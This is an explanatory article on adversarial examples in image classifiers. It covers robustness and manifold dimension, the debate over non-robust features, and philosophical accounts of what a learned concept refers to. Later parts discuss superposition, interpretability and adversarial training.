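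### Networks that are harder to fool

Salvatore and colleagues think the size of these manifolds explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" manifold reaches nearly everywhere, every photograph of a dog is close to it, and a tiny change is enough to move the photograph onto it. If they are right, networks that are harder to fool should have manifolds of lower dimension.

They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly when a set of strong attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. By both measures, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce dimension. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for photographs.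 A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

Samples from four of the 18 networks show what changes along the way:

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

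In the two most robust of these networks, a search that started from random noise and maximised only the network's confidence produced images that a person would recognise for a few classes, such as a horse or a dog. Networks are usually made this robust by adversarial training, which trains them on altered images with the correct labels.

The recognisable samples are also the closest match to the animal dummies. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, but they assigned more than 90% to every sample. So the recognisable horse got higher confidence than most photographs of real horses do, and confidence in real photographs was far enough below the maximum for the difference to be meaningful.

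The correlation is real, but part of it may come from the method. Searches on robust networks travelled further from their starting static. The squared distance from the static to the manifold was close to zero for the manifolds of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. For comparison, the squared distance between two random pictures of static is 512. A picture that travels further loses more of its original static, which alone would lower the participation ratio. The searches also never yielded a complete set of samples for two combinations of network and class, and the researchers left out networks whose defences hide the gradient because sampling them would have taken too much computing.

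### Why dimension is not size

All ten manifolds, including "cat", can have nearly full dimension without any of them filling most of image space, just as a cupboard is three-dimensional but fills only part of a room. At most one class can have a confidence above 0.9 for any given picture, so the manifolds don't overlap, and on average each takes up a tenth of the space or less.

Salvatore and colleagues' own model of the geometry makes the same point. They replaced the manifold with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions, and worked out the expected squared distance to it from a random picture:

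$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{distance}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. They chose large radii to match their estimate of an ordinary network's manifold, and with these the squared distance falls from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. But if R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6, or 512, whatever d is. A manifold comes close to every picture only if it is wide as well as high-dimensional, and the participation ratio doesn't measure width.

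Comparing the network with photographs is also a little unfair to the network, because photographs of cats are a narrow sample of what people would accept as pictures of a cat. People would also accept drawings, cartoons and photographs with a good deal of noise. Repeatedly replacing the outer half of one CIFAR-10 cat photograph's pixel values with fresh static produces a set of images with a participation ratio of about 1,536, and people would probably still see the cat in each one. The contrast between 10 and 3,060 therefore overstates how much narrower the human concept is, although people would be unlikely to accept pure static as a cat.

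The sampler is also biased in the other direction. The network's "cat" manifold includes every real photograph of a cat that the network labels as one with enough confidence, but a search that starts from static and stops at the first success almost never produces such a photograph. We therefore can't use the samples to estimate what share of the manifold is recognisable.

Low dimension isn't always a good sign. Fort and colleagues tested robustness to random noise and other ordinary damage to pictures, with no attacker involved, and found that more robust networks had manifolds of higher dimension, the opposite of what Salvatore and colleagues found. More training pictures also raised the dimension, while averaging several networks together lowered it and improved accuracy. When they shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them and learned nothing about cats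 in general, its manifolds had a lower dimension than with the correct labels.

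## Patterns people cannot see, and what a learned concept refers to

An image classifier is trained only to match people's labels, such as "bedroom", to a collection of photographs. If the photographs also contain patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the labels, the network may have learned those too. When it labels an image of static "bedroom", calling that a mistake assumes that its concept refers to bedrooms. Some of these apparent mistakes could be correct detections of the patterns people can't see.

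### Features that help and features that hold up

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs do contain such patterns and that adversarial examples work by changing them. They define a feature as any function f that takes a picture x and returns a number, such as how furry the picture looks. In the simplest case there are two classes, and the label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Each feature is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over real pictures. A feature is useful if it tends to agree in sign with the label:

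$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over real pictures. A useful feature is also robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst change δ from some permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label on real pictures, but a permitted change to the pictures can remove or reverse that correlation. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 on real pictures and has the right sign for 90% of them. Its average agreement with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a permitted change can shift the feature by at most 0.3, the agreement falls to 0.5 at worst, so the feature is robust. If a permitted change can shift it by 2, the agreement can fall to −1.2, and the feature then points to the wrong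 class on every picture.

Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally, because it never tests them on altered pictures. Ears and tails are no more useful to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### Learning "cat" from pictures of birds

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features exist in real photographs by building a training set whose labels would look mostly wrong to a person. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture until the network assigned it to that class, limiting the change to 0.5 in the 2-norm. This is equivalent to moving each of the picture's 3,072 values by about 2 steps out of 255. Finally, they relabelled each altered picture with its target class, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled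 photographs.

They chose the target classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. The rule assigned each picture the next class on the list, so every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird. They also ran both versions on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
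| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned the word "cat" from the rule-based set would apply it to birds. The network made this kind of mistake on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, giving the answer that the rule would predict. But it gave the correct answer for 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never seen a correctly labelled picture.

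The alterations must have supplied the information, because nothing else connected the pictures labelled "cat" with cats. If the alterations had exploited a quirk of the first network, the second network would have learned to detect that quirk and would not have found it in real photographs.

Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary would produce that failure. The classifier with the score u + 10v separates pandas (u = −1) from gibbons (u = 1), and v is 0 in every real picture. The smallest change that takes a panda to the boundary moves it to about u = −0.99, v = 0.10, and a gibbon moves to about u = 0.99, v = −0.10. A second classifier trained on these changed pictures with the labels swapped could learn that gibbons have positive v, which doesn't help with real pictures, or that they have negative u, which is wrong for every real picture. Either way, it does no better than guessing on real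 pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore count their result as evidence against explaining adversarial examples by tilted boundaries.

They also repeated the rule-based experiment using an adversarially trained network to make the alterations. Such a network relies little on non-robust features, so its alterations should contain little information about the target class. The new network got only 5.8% of the test photographs right and gave the rule's answer for 65.5%.

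Shared features would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Objections and replies

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result with their own code. The objections concern how to interpret that result.

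The alterations may also shift visible features slightly towards the target class. When targets are random, visible features have no other connection to the labels, so a network could learn from these small shifts. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten provably robust features, and it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The same method scored 6.8% when trained on the rule-based pictures, which is worse than guessing. The random-target result is therefore weaker evidence for invisible patterns than it appears, but the rule-based result does not seem to have this problem.

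Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no information of this kind. Nakkiran altered pictures to push one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right answer. These pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on relabelled pictures of this kind classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for such cases.

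Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns. The pictures were black or white with slight noise, with black and white 2 apart in pixel value, and a tenth of the pictures had the wrong label. A classifier that used overall brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

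In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Some do, which is enough to support their main point that fixing a network's bugs will not make it safe from attack. They also noted that Nakkiran's pictures did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

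Nakkiran raised a more abstract objection, that the definition is vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real pictures. In the panda example, u is robust and u + 10v is not, yet the two are equal whenever v is 0. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) calls such mixtures of a useful feature and a useless one "contaminated". Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition includes these mixtures. Their experiment still excludes them, because a network that learned from a change in v alone would fail on real photographs.

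Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the result is a special case of learning from another network's errors. Unaltered pictures can also teach a network to classify real photographs, even when every label is wrong, if the labels are a trained network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a network that might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A second network trained on that mistake will learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They saw this as support for their view, because a pattern passed on between networks helps only if it is present in real photographs.

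Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a later objection that is harder to answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argued that a truly useful feature should help under any learning method. They took a classifier trained on labelled pictures and altered pictures so that only its robust features, or only its non-robust ones, matched the class. They then trained networks on the altered pictures in four ways: with labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy achieved with the altered pictures by the accuracy achieved with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the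 same design.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of learning. That description seems right, but a pattern can predict the label "cat" without helping to fill in a hidden patch. The comparison shows that how useful these patterns are depends on the learner, and it doesn't contradict the original finding about labels.

The patterns may also be less strange than they look. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An altered bird would then resemble the robin's tuft of feathers, but with a cue too faint for people to notice.

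### What the frog's detector means

When a classifier responds to two things that go together in its training pictures, it is unclear which of them its learned concept refers to. Philosophers of mind have long discussed a similar question about frogs. A frog snaps at flies and also at small lead pellets thrown past it, and the same detector in its visual system responds to both. The detector could mean "fly", in which case the frog is wrong about pellets, or "small dark moving thing", in which case the frog is right about both but has the bad luck to swallow something that isn't food.

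A third answer, "fly or pellet", follows from the simplest theory, that a detector means whatever sets it off. On this theory a detector could never be mistaken, because anything that set it off would be part of its meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". If the theory were applied to a classifier, "lion" would mean "lion or certain kinds of static", and the classifier's label for every fooling image would be correct.

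**Fred Dretske** explained what a concept refers to by how it is learned. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is a cat only if, given the signal, it is certain to be a cat. During a learning period, a teacher makes sure that the learner's state responds only to cats, and this fixes what the state means. If a small dog triggers the state later, that is an error. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske instead argued that a learned state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. It acquires that function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. The frog's detector is inborn, so its function has to come from evolution.

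A classifier fits the first account better than any animal does. It learns from labelled examples, and its training ends at a definite moment, when the engineers stop adjusting the weights, whereas critics had objected that nobody can say when an animal's learning period ends. But the account's requirement of certainty is too strict, because AlexNet never classified all its photographs correctly. And if Ilyas and colleagues are correct, the photographs labelled "cat" contained both cats and a pattern people cannot see, and training strengthened the response to both. A defender of Dretske could answer that if an altered photograph of a bird had appeared during training, its label would have counted against "cat". That answer works, but it bases the concept's meaning on the teacher's standard rather than on what the network's state indicated during training.

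The network trained on altered birds shows the difficulty with the learning-period account. Its training data paired the label "cat" only with altered birds, so on this account its "cat" should mean something like "altered bird", and it would be making a mistake when it correctly labels a real cat.

**Jerry Fodor** proposed a different test in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Suppose a horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow". If cows stopped causing that thought, such horses would stop too, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and it makes thinking "cow" an error in this case. The frog, however, snaps at both flies and pellets because they are small, dark and moving, and its response to such things doesn't depend on its response to flies in particular. So Fodor held that the frog is snapping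 at small dark things and makes no mistake about pellets.

For a classifier, the question is whether altered birds would still produce the answer "cat" if real cats no longer did. Real cats produce it partly through the invisible pattern, and altered birds produce it almost entirely through that pattern. The response to cats therefore depends partly on the response to the pattern, so the pattern is in the same position as "small dark moving thing". The gibberish caption that Salvatore and colleagues gave CLIP is a clearer case. Static matched it well although it refers to nothing, so that match can't depend on a response to the real thing. If static matches "bedroom" for the same reason, it isn't an error about bedrooms by Fodor's test. The test concerns what the responses depend on now, not how they arose, so it doesn't matter that the network would have no response to any of these inputs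 if it had never been trained on photographs.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan explained what a signal means by looking at what uses it. The frog's detector guides its tongue, which feeds its stomach. This helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the small dark thing was food. The detector's signal therefore means "frog food", and signalling at a pellet is an error even in a pond where pellets outnumber flies.

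A classifier has no ancestors in this sense, but training does keep whatever weights work. What its answers mean then depends on what counts as their user. If it is the training procedure, which compares the answers with the stored labels, "cat" would mean roughly "picture that the labellers call a cat", including any they got wrong. If it is the people who later use the classifier to find cats, the answer would mean that the picture shows a cat. For an ordinary classifier, these two meanings fit nearly the same pictures. They conflict for the network trained on altered birds, because only birds had the stored label "cat", while the researchers who tested the network counted "cat" as correct only for cats.

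### Real patterns that mislead

People debating Ilyas and colleagues' result tend to assume that a pattern is either a real property of cats or random noise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the method of observing it. An artefact can be useful for prediction, but people need to know how it arises to tell what they can safely conclude from it.

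Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is good evidence of where the light source was and how bright it was, but its shape depends on the lens, and it is not an object in the scene. Similarly, when cycling through a particular forest in Germany, Buckner regularly saw the jagged shimmer that accompanies some migraines, probably because sunlight was flickering through the trees. The shimmer predicted the forest perfectly but was not a feature of it.

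A pattern can be both informative and misleading, as an example from mathematics shows. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. An observer could use the overshoot to locate the jump very accurately, but would misjudge the signal's height from it.

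Buckner allows that some non-robust features may not be artefacts. Some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that people can't. A network might likewise detect real properties of cats that people miss. Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "green" and "grue", so we can't tell from the evidence alone whether to expect green or blue emeralds afterwards. Willard Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours the useful categories. A network has no such history, so it may group things differently, sometimes for the worse and perhaps sometimes for the better.

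Buckner suggests two ways to identify artefacts. One is to apply many methods to the same data, because a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any single method. Li and colleagues' comparison is close to this test, and non-robust features did badly in it. The other is to intervene. Medicine that prevented the migraine would remove the shimmer but leave the forest unchanged, which shows that the shimmer was never part of the forest. How to apply this to photographs is less clear, since painting out a cat's whiskers doesn't change the cat either, even though the whiskers are part of it.

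### Three verdicts on an adversarial cat

A photograph of a bird can be altered so that a network trained on correctly labelled photographs classifies it as a cat. On Millikan's account this is an error because the labellers would have said "bird", and this holds whether the user of the network's output is the training procedure or a person looking for cats. It is also an error on Dretske's account, provided that the labellers' standard determines what the network was being trained to recognise.

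Fodor's test suggests that the classifier is correctly detecting something other than a cat, at least when the alteration adds a pattern that real cats also have. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because the pattern does predict the label, and the answer looks absurd only by people's idea of similarity. An adversarial example of the kind Nakkiran calls a bug is harder to interpret this way, since it shares no useful pattern with real cats. The particular network's weights determine whether its response to the bug depends on its response to cats.

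Buckner thinks the case may have no determinate answer. People usually make adversarial pictures just to get humans and networks to disagree, so there is often no fact about what a picture "really" depicts that could settle which of them is right. That view seems too strong for the bird photograph, since a real bird was in front of the camera, but it fits evolved static much better, because static was never a picture of anything.

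None of these views implies that the altered photograph shows a cat. That is enough for premise 2 of the argument about AI, because the argument takes a concept's referent to be whatever the concept ought to pick out, and people wanted this one to pick out cats. The choice between the views matters more for how to fix the problem. More photographs might correct a plain error about cats, but if the network is accurately detecting a pattern that accompanies cats in photographs, more photographs of the same kind will only confirm that pattern.

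## Whether the concept or the search is at fault

According to premise 3 of the argument about AI, when CLIP matches static to "a photo of a bedroom", the learned concept is at fault. Alternatively, the concept may be serviceable, with exceptions that only an unusual search would find. One test is to run a different search on the same network. If this produces images of bedrooms, the network has learned something about bedrooms that the first search didn't reveal. Another test is to retrain the network differently and repeat the original search. If the search no longer finds static, the earlier training was at least partly responsible.

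### The same model with a different search

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed the search. Their method adjusts a picture to raise its CLIP score with a caption and follows the pixel gradient, as the searches that ended in static did. But they build the picture differently. Instead of adjusting 224 × 224 separate pixels, they add up layers of many resolutions, from a single block of colour to a full-size grid:

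$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r \in \rho} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

P_r is a layer of r × r pixels, ρ is the set of resolutions, and "resize" stretches each layer to full size. The tanh function limits the sum to between −1 and 1, which keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. At each of 100 steps, the search makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels, adds noise, and adjusts all the layers at once to raise the copies' average score in three CLIP models.

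Although nobody had trained CLIP to produce pictures, the results are recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland or Cambridge on a winter night. The method can also produce imperfect but identifiable national flags.

Fort and Whitaker also left out parts of the method to see which ones matter. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the usual noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models produced some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the layers produced a natural-looking picture. They give only one example picture for each stage, which shows that the layers can help but not how often or by how much. A single CLIP model was enough, although some CLIP models made poor pictures for no obvious reason.

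### What the layers contribute

The other layers change only which pictures the search reaches first, because the full-size layer can represent any picture by itself, including static. In the layer that is a single block, each colour value covers all 50,176 pixels, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. If the pixel slopes average 0.001 but typically differ from the average by 0.1 in either direction, the differences dominate when the search changes each pixel separately, and the picture turns to static. The single block has a slope of 50,176 × 0.001, or about 50, so the search changes all the pixels together, by about 500 times as much as it would change a typical pixel alone. Layers of intermediate resolution favour medium-sized patterns in the same way.

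The layers therefore account for much of the pictures' smoothness. Fort and Whitaker point out that contrast in their pictures falls off from coarse patterns to fine ones at the rate typical of photographs. But adding up random layers at doubling resolutions would produce roughly the same rate without a model, so this is weak evidence about CLIP.

The content has to come from CLIP, because the layers are the same whether the caption describes the Swiss flag or the Brazilian one. Fort and Whitaker also ran the search with a photograph as the target instead of a caption. CLIP reduces the photograph's 150,528 values to 512 numbers, from which the search recovered the main objects, the layout and the colours, but not the fine details.

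Even a search that favours natural-looking pictures can drift towards images that score well but aren't good pictures of the subject. Fort and Whitaker's search tended to write the caption into the picture, so they subtracted part of the score for "Optical Character Recognition". They did the same for "multiple exposure", because otherwise images piled up on top of each other. Repeated elements had also raised AlexNet's confidence in Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images.

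This is strong evidence that CLIP has a usable concept of a volcano, but it doesn't show that the concept excludes static. Fort and Whitaker think that the images matching a caption include both recognisable scenes and noise, and they give no scores that would show which match better. Searching for images with a high CLIP score, without the layers, shifts and noise, would still produce static.

### Networks that have learned nothing

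Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples. Such a network has no concepts, so its answers can't be right or wrong, but we can still measure how far a picture has to move before the answer changes. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that this distance is small for most random convolutional networks of a fixed depth, including networks that, like AlexNet, replace negative results with zero. The proof relies on the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a region containing a fair share of the space usually passes close to nearly every point in it. Each of the network's two answers covers a fair share of the possible pictures, so nearly every picture is close to one that gets the other answer.

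Daniely's proof doesn't provide a way of finding the nearby picture. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single step along the gradient will do, with a probability of at least 95%. A simpler version of their argument uses many tiny steps. Let the network's answer be the sign of its score H(x). With high probability, three things are true:

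- The score is no further than a from zero.
- The gradient has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the picture.

Within that distance, the gradient's length is always at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. Following it for the whole distance therefore changes the score by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than a, so the sign flips. The important point is that a and C don't depend on how many pixels the picture has. If both are 1, a distance of 2 is enough. An AlexNet-sized picture of uniform mid-grey is 194 units from black, so by comparison the change is tiny. (Daniely and Mehalel assume that the network's units respond smoothly, which excludes AlexNet's, though they expect a similar result there. They also assume a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much.)

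A network can therefore be easy to fool without having learned a bad concept. It is less clear how much this explains about trained networks. The theorem depends on the score being close to zero, but training pushes photographs away from the boundary, so their scores may start much further from zero. Tanay and Griffin raised the same objection to the argument from weighted sums.

Random weights also can't explain why adversarial examples transfer. If two networks have independent random weights, their gradients are as likely to point against each other as along each other, so a change that fools one doesn't tend to fool the other. Trained networks often share adversarial examples, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of these carry real information about the labels. Something the networks learned must be responsible for those examples.

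### Too many features in too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis attribute the fault to how the network stores what it has learned. Researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as whiskers, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. It can store more features if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the features are present at once.

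Overlap between feature directions causes false readings. If feature i is present with strength a_i, then feature j appears to be present with strength a_i⟨f_i, f_j⟩, where ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ is the overlap between the directions f_i and f_j. The overlap is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same.

Gorton and Lewis studied this in a toy network that squeezes 100 feature values into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

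$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

x is the list of 100 feature values, h is the list of 20 numbers, and x′ is the attempted recovery of x. W holds the directions, and b holds an offset for each feature. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a slightly negative offset can remove small false readings.

If the 100 directions are spread evenly through the 20 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.2. One feature at strength 1 then causes false readings of about 0.2 in the others, which an offset of −0.2 removes. But suppose an attacker changes all 100 values by 0.1, each in whichever direction raises one chosen feature. That feature's reading rises by

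0.1 + 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.08.

The whole change has a length of 1 in the 2-norm. Without overlap, the best change of that length would raise only the chosen feature, increasing its reading by 1. Overlap makes the attack about twice as strong. Gorton and Lewis add that an attack can also exploit overlaps in each later layer. If the gain repeated in full over eight layers, the attack would be about 350 times as strong, although the best change for one layer won't usually suit the next.

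To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 toy networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored and the more damage an attack of a fixed relative size did, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new networks partly on attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features, and in the one example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large. Some were harder to fool than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as the number.

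For the toy network, this is good evidence of cause and effect in both directions. In a real classifier, nobody can set the amount of superposition or even count the features, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. More superposition should make the output harder to rebuild. They compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, whose adversarial training had allowed image changes of up to 0, 1, 3 or 5 units in the 2-norm. The more robust the version, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its layers' outputs with a given number of features.

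Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but Ilyas and colleagues' work suggests another. An adversarially trained network relies less on non-robust features, so its layers may have fewer features to represent. That would also reduce superposition, but the network would be harder to fool because it had dropped the non-robust features rather than because the remaining ones overlapped less.

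At ResNet18's last stage, ordinary pictures activated an average of 126 autoencoder features. Projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack, raised this to 351, as expected if it works by exciting many overlapping features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. That method also fools ordinary classifiers, so fooling one can't require a large rise at the last stage.

If superposition is the main cause, premise 3 is true in a limited sense. The network could have learned the right concept of a cat but stored it in a way that lets other features interfere with it. Gorton and Lewis expect this interference to be hard to fix, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, and a robust network would have to give up some of that advantage.

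### Whether the neurons are mixed

Much of the evidence for superposition in real networks came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network that labelled the panda a gibbon. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes lower its output.

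InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata reports that after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He attributes the earlier confusion to the architecture and to weak tools. He also describes a process in which a neuron acquires related offshoots as it learns. For example, a neuron in a language model detects "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

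Other recent work on language models partly supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its computation about as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder do. They used this finding to build a method that traces the computation directly through the neurons.

How many neurons have a single meaning is still in dispute. Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, taken separately) had one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 90% isn't comparable to an earlier figure of 1.7%. A fairer comparison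 uses one model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

Superposition could occur even if every neuron had one clear job, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their results to a shared list of 1,600 numbers for each piece of text, so the directions in which they write can't all be perpendicular. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes measurements of this kind of overlap between the directions for different words in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The overlap shrinks as the models get wider, at the rate that the theory of superposition predicts.

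The new work removes some of the old evidence for superposition but doesn't refute Gorton and Lewis's mechanism. A direct test would be to attack the version of InceptionV1 with readable neurons. If it is as easy to fool as the original, mixed neurons were not the cause. The results for ResNet-50 hint at this outcome, because its designers also changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, and it still labelled nearly blank images with high confidence. Even a neuron that detects V shapes perfectly is a possible weakness, because it can respond to a V that isn't part of a cat or car.

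### Training against the search

If the fault lies in what networks learn, different training should reduce it. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training, in which the altered pictures keep their correct labels, as a problem with two competing parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and J is the loss on a picture with the correct label y. The inner part finds the most damaging change δ within the limit ε, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the pictures that result. Because the weights keep changing, the computer has to search for new damaging changes for every batch.

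The two panda classifiers from Tanay and Griffin's account, with the scores u and u + 10v, show why this helps. On real pictures, v is 0 and both classifiers give the correct answer a lead of 1. A change of length 0.5 can reduce the first classifier's lead by 0.5, which leaves its answer correct, but it can reduce the second's by 0.5 × √101, or about 5, which makes its answer wrong. Ordinary training does not favour either classifier, but adversarial training penalises the second heavily.

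On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 87% of unaltered test pictures and about 46% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 94% on unaltered pictures and about 74% under attack, the best result on the RobustBench ranking at the time. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and millions of extra training pictures made by image generators. On ImageNet, where RobustBench halves the limit to 4/255, the leading networks at that time classified about 60% of pictures correctly under attack.

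The remaining gap on CIFAR-10 may be smaller than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues asked a few people to label altered pictures that had fooled their network, and estimated that people would get only about 90% of the test right. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some of the changes altered what a picture appeared to show. The researchers also projected that accuracy would level off at about the same figure with larger networks and more data, but that reaching it would take an impractical amount of computing.

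Robust accuracy also measures only how well a network resists small changes to a picture. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 to a photograph could still label static a lion, because static is much further than that from any photograph. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argued that the limit on the size of changes has misled the field. Rotating a picture slightly can greatly change its pixel values although people barely notice, and removing a few important edges is a small change that can alter what people see. Borji also notes that adversarial training requires extra computing and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

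### What the search finds in a robust classifier

In practice, adversarial training also affects images far from the training examples. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues used a single robust classifier to generate pictures, repair damaged ones and turn sketches into realistic images. They used gradient ascent on the pixels, which produces fooling images with ordinary networks but produced recognisable animals and objects with the robust classifier. Researchers have since used robust networks to design image changes that also shift people's judgements.

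Santurkar and colleagues had some help from their starting point, a blurry random image with the typical colours and layout of the class they wanted to generate, rather than plain static. Salvatore and colleagues started from static, and their most robust network led to recognisable images for only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Schott and colleagues' unrecognisable images also fooled an adversarially trained digit network.

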